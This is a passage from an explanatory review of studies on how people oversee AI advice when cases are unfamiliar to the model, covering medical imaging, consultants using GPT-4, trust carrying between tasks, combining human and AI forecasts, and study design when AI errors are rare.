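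The person using an aid can also create the shift. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (2025), 20 medical students and physicians each scanned the same five patients and then ran an AI on their own scans. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent depending on the user. Since the patients were the same, the differences must have come from how people took the images and used the software. Participants' biopsy recommendations were right 69.8 percent of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2 percent afterwards. The study had only five patients, one of whom had cancer, so it provides little evidence about accuracy in general. But it shows that a model can receive unfamiliar images even when the patient is typical of those it was trained on, which studies that give every reader the same finished images can't detect.

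### Before applying a crowdworker result

Anyone who wants to apply a crowdworker result to professionals should ask:

- **What can the professionals see that the model can't?** The hotline screeners had correct records and the call itself. Professionals who see only the model's inputs are closer to the crowdworkers in Liu and colleagues' bail task, who did little better than chance on young defendants.
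- **How accurate are they on the shifted cases without the AI?** Job titles are a poor substitute for measurement, as the primary-care doctors' results on dark skin show.
- **Is the task to recognise something or to forecast it?** Training may let a dermatologist see that a label is wrong. No amount of training tells a judge for certain who will miss a court date.
- **Did the original study use shifted cases or wrong advice on ordinary ones?** Only shifted cases can show whether people notice that a case is unfamiliar to the AI.
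- **When does the advice appear, and what does an override cost?** People who answer first may defend their answer. Those who need a supervisor's signature may give way more easily.
- **Which decision matters?** In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists saw deliberately wrong estimates of breast-cancer risk. In 19.4 percent of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A study that scored only the category would have missed this.
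- **Can the institution run a small test of its own?** *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and reporting results by experience and by how staff acquired the images. The test should include patients the model's training data did not cover, with some cases read without the AI.

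## Judging whether the results carry over to language models

Liu and colleagues knew that a 19-year-old defendant was out-of-distribution for their bail model because they had kept everyone under 25 out of its training data. Most users and researchers can't tell whether a question is out-of-distribution for a large language model, because they don't know what was in the enormous collection of documents it was trained on. They also can't judge by how unusual the question looks, since the documents may include an odd question dozens of times and nothing close to an ordinary-looking one.

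Byun and Wilder point out that models also keep changing and people keep finding new uses for them, so a user rarely knows how accurate a model is on the task at hand. Researchers studying oversight under distribution shift therefore use substitutes: tasks the model does badly, languages with less training text, or new topics.

### What the substitutes can show

A task that the model does badly guarantees errors for people to catch, so it can measure how much harm wrong advice does. But a model can fail even on material that appeared often in its training data. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI systems that miscount the letters in common words. Counting the letters is hard for the model even though the words are familiar. A task the model does badly therefore tests how people respond to its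 weaknesses, which may have nothing to do with gaps in the training data.

Switching to a less well-served language comes closer to a covariate shift, because the task can stay the same and native speakers may find it just as easy. Some developers also publish how much of their training text is in each language. *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) cites figures of 78.99 percent English and 2.11 percent Spanish for Google's PaLM 2.

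Researchers can't predict from a small share how far accuracy will fall. According to the same paper, GPT-4 scored 85.5 percent in English and 84 percent in Spanish on a broad test of knowledge. But a small Llama 2 model defined 42 of 100 Spanish words correctly and used three of them correctly in context. Researchers have to measure the drop for their own model and task. They also need bilingual participants, or some other way to separate the effect of the language from differences between the people who speak it.

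Testing on new topics keeps the task and the language the same, but a topic that is new to the participants or to the researchers' dataset can still be familiar to the model. Questions about events after the training data ends are safer because the data can't contain the answers, though it probably contains reports of similar events.

### Consultants with GPT-4 in 2023

A well-known experiment with a task beyond the model's ability is now mostly of historical interest. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied 758 employees of the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group. They first released their results in September 2023. The AI was GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, then the most capable model available. The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between tasks on which AI improves people's performance and tasks on which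 it worsens it. The paper calls it jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides.

About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, a task on which GPT-4 did well. Those who had access to GPT-4 worked faster, and graders scored their answers about 30 percent higher. The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that seemed complete and interview notes with details that changed the answer. The researchers had adjusted this task over several rounds of testing so that GPT-4, given the same material, would reach the wrong conclusion unless someone guided it.

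The researchers randomly assigned these 373 people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write good prompts. Graders who did not know the right answer also rated each recommendation's coherence from 1 to 10.

| Condition | People | Correct | Average time | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
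| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 125 | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Taken together, the two groups with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less accurate than the group without it. This reversed the benefit over the unaided person, but the choice of task made a reversal almost certain. If GPT-4's own answer was always wrong, any influence it had would lower accuracy. The experiment is best read as an estimate of how much wrong advice lowers accuracy, which was 14 to 24 points. In Bansal and colleagues' three tasks, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points.

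The estimate also rests on a single business case, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge. With 373 consultants, they could estimate the effect on this case fairly well, but another case might give a very different figure. The experiment also has no familiar version of the task for comparison, since the shoe designers were different people doing different work.

Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI's recommendation. The shorter working times fit this explanation, but consultants with GPT-4 also worked faster on the shoe task, where their results improved. The group with the prompting overview did worst, which might mean learning to use the tool made people trust it more, but the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

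Even among consultants who got the wrong answer, those who had used GPT-4 received higher coherence ratings for their recommendations than those who had not. A manager checking the memos by the quality of the argument would therefore have been less likely to spot the errors.

Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so these figures don't estimate how today's models affect consultants. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new release can bring any given task within AI's ability. How people respond to a plausible wrong answer may have changed less, but that is uncertain too, because ChatGPT had been public for only a few months when the experiment took place, and users have since had much more time to learn how such systems fail.

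### Does failure on one task change reliance on another?

People use the same language model for many tasks, so their experience with it on one task may affect how much they trust it on the next. Anthis and colleagues tested whether it matters which tasks the model gets wrong. Their 577 US participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

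Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The rules gave them an incentive to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth. The average bid was 27 cents after one error in ten, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who took these error rates at face value would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a fall of 20 cents instead of six. This comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams and may have doubted their ability to do so.

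The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because easy failures are more surprising. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, not a significant difference (p = 0.16). An exploratory analysis found an effect after five errors among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI.

A surprising failure can warn people that a model's abilities don't match their expectations, and most participants don't seem to have treated it as a warning. But the main tests compare average bids across all the new diagrams. A sensible user would bid less on the kind of diagram the tool gets wrong and more on the other kind, and an average can hide both changes. Participants also bid before seeing any output, so the experiment measures willingness to use the tool, not the ability to reject a wrong answer.

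#### Errors on an unrelated task

Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether an AI's errors on one task affect how much people rely on it for an unrelated task. Their 611 participants predicted how much water two invented crops would need. They were given a simple rule for one crop but had to learn the other from experience. For each prediction, they could use their own answer or delegate to a simulated AI. The AI was more accurate than almost all of them on both crops, even when it made systematic errors.

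People delegated less on the easy crop when the AI made errors on the hard one, even though its predictions for the easy crop were the best possible. They tended to delegate more on the hard crop when the AI made errors on the easy one, perhaps because they concluded that it specialized in the task they found difficult. Errors on unfamiliar cases could therefore make an overseer more or less willing to use the AI on other cases, depending partly on which cases the overseer can judge without help.

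Biswas and colleagues found a similar effect between languages. They asked 32 bilingual writers to write fundraising advertisements in English and Spanish with an assistant built on a small Llama 3.1 model. They confirmed in tests that the model was worse in Spanish at following instructions and writing persuasively, though not at paraphrasing. Writers who started in Spanish later used the English assistant less than those who started in English.

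The size of this effect is uncertain because there were only 16 writers in each order. One of the two main measures, a feature's share of all uses of the assistant, is also hard to interpret, since the share for drafting new text can fall just because writers used the editing features more. The change in use did not affect how much money readers gave to the charity. Since an advertisement has no single correct answer, the study can't show whether writers became better or worse at catching errors.

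People can be right to carry an impression of an AI from one task to another. The two crops were unrelated by design, but the same language model produces both the Spanish and the English text, so a reasoning failure in one language may be evidence of a similar weakness in the other. To show that people generalise too much, a study has to compare the change in their trust with the model's measured accuracy on both tasks.

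#### Beliefs that change slowly

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) directly tracked people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy. Their 240 participants moved between checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images, with scripted AI output that had a fixed accuracy on each task. Rating the AI's accuracy ten points higher at the end of one task was associated with rating it three to four points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but at only about half the rate that probability theory prescribes.

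Suppose one user finishes a familiar task believing the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and another believes it is right 60 percent of the time. The first would start the next task with an estimate 9 to 12 points higher than the second, and if the AI is weak at that task, would take longer than necessary to find out. Users who get no feedback may never find out, particularly if they judge the AI by how often it agrees with them.

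Scripted output lets researchers set the AI's accuracy exactly and keeps the results from depending on one model's abilities. But scripted errors may be easier or harder to notice than a real language model's fluent, well-argued errors, so these studies are better evidence about how trust spreads than about how many errors people catch.

### Combining forecasts on new topics

An institution might try to avoid these problems by learning from past cases how much weight to give the person and the model. Byun and Wilder tested whether such weights work on new topics. They combined human and AI forecasts statistically and did not observe anyone making a decision with AI advice.

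They used two collections of forecasts. One came from ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and the other covered the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The AI forecasts came from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. Each time, the researchers fitted this formula to all topics but one and applied it to the last:

estimate = β₀ + β₁ × human forecast + β₂ × AI forecast

On two of the four ForecastBench topics and seven of the ten survey topics, the formula fitted to the other topics had a higher error than the same formula fitted to half of the left-out topic's own cases and tested on the other half. Some of the differences were tiny, but on immigration attitudes the average squared error was about six times as high (0.00294 compared with 0.00047), and on the credibility of sexual misconduct claims it was about 54 percent higher.

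The ForecastBench results suggest a mistake in the coding of the forecasts or outcomes. Answering 50 percent to every question would give an average squared error of no more than 0.25, yet the paper reports 0.514 for the human forecasters and 0.451 for GPT-5. GPT-5's error fell to 0.216 when it was instructed to be unreasonable and go in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. Fitting the formula could correct the mistake if it is a simple reversal, but the survey results are safer evidence.

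Byun and Wilder tested whether a measure of how human and AI forecasts move together could warn that the formula would fail, without requiring knowledge of the outcomes. The formula did not consistently fail on topics where this measure had changed. Among the survey topics, the measure changed most on political representation, but the formula from the other topics did slightly better there than the topic's own.

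In this test, the left-out topics are new to the formula but not necessarily to the language model, whose training data may include a lot of text about immigration attitudes. The analysis therefore shows that a formula for combining judgements can fail on a new topic, but not that the topic was out of distribution for the model.

### When errors become rare

More accurate models make oversight harder to study. Suppose each participant judges 20 cases. If the AI is right 84 percent of the time, as in Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, only about 3 percent of participants will see no errors. If it is right 98 percent of the time, about two-thirds will see none. Those participants get almost no practice at catching errors, and each correct answer gives them more reason to stop checking.

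A more accurate AI is also harder to improve on. At 98 percent accuracy on a yes-or-no task, people must be more than 49 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one. Someone who catches half of the AI's errors will improve on it only if they reject no more than about one in 100 of its correct answers. An AI this accurate would be well above the break-even points in Bansal and colleagues' data, so people would probably still do better with it than without it. But if its accuracy fell to 90 percent on some unfamiliar group of cases, errors there would be five times as common, and users who had seldom seen one might not notice.

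Researchers also need many more cases when the tool is more accurate. A tool that is 84 percent accurate makes eight errors on 50 reviews. At 98 percent it makes only one, and it would take 400 reviews to get eight. Filling the test set with errors would reduce the number of cases needed, but it changes the behaviour under study. Anthis and colleagues found that people relied on the tool less after seeing more errors, so a test in which half of the answers are wrong could make overreliance look rarer than it would be in ordinary use.

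A better approach is to collect many errors but show each person only a few. Researchers could run the model on 4,000 cases with known answers. At 98 percent accuracy, it would make about 80 errors. If 1,000 participants then judged 20 cases each, with errors appearing at their natural rate, they would make about 400 judgements on cases the model got wrong, or about five for each of the 80. A separate group should judge the same 80 cases without the AI.
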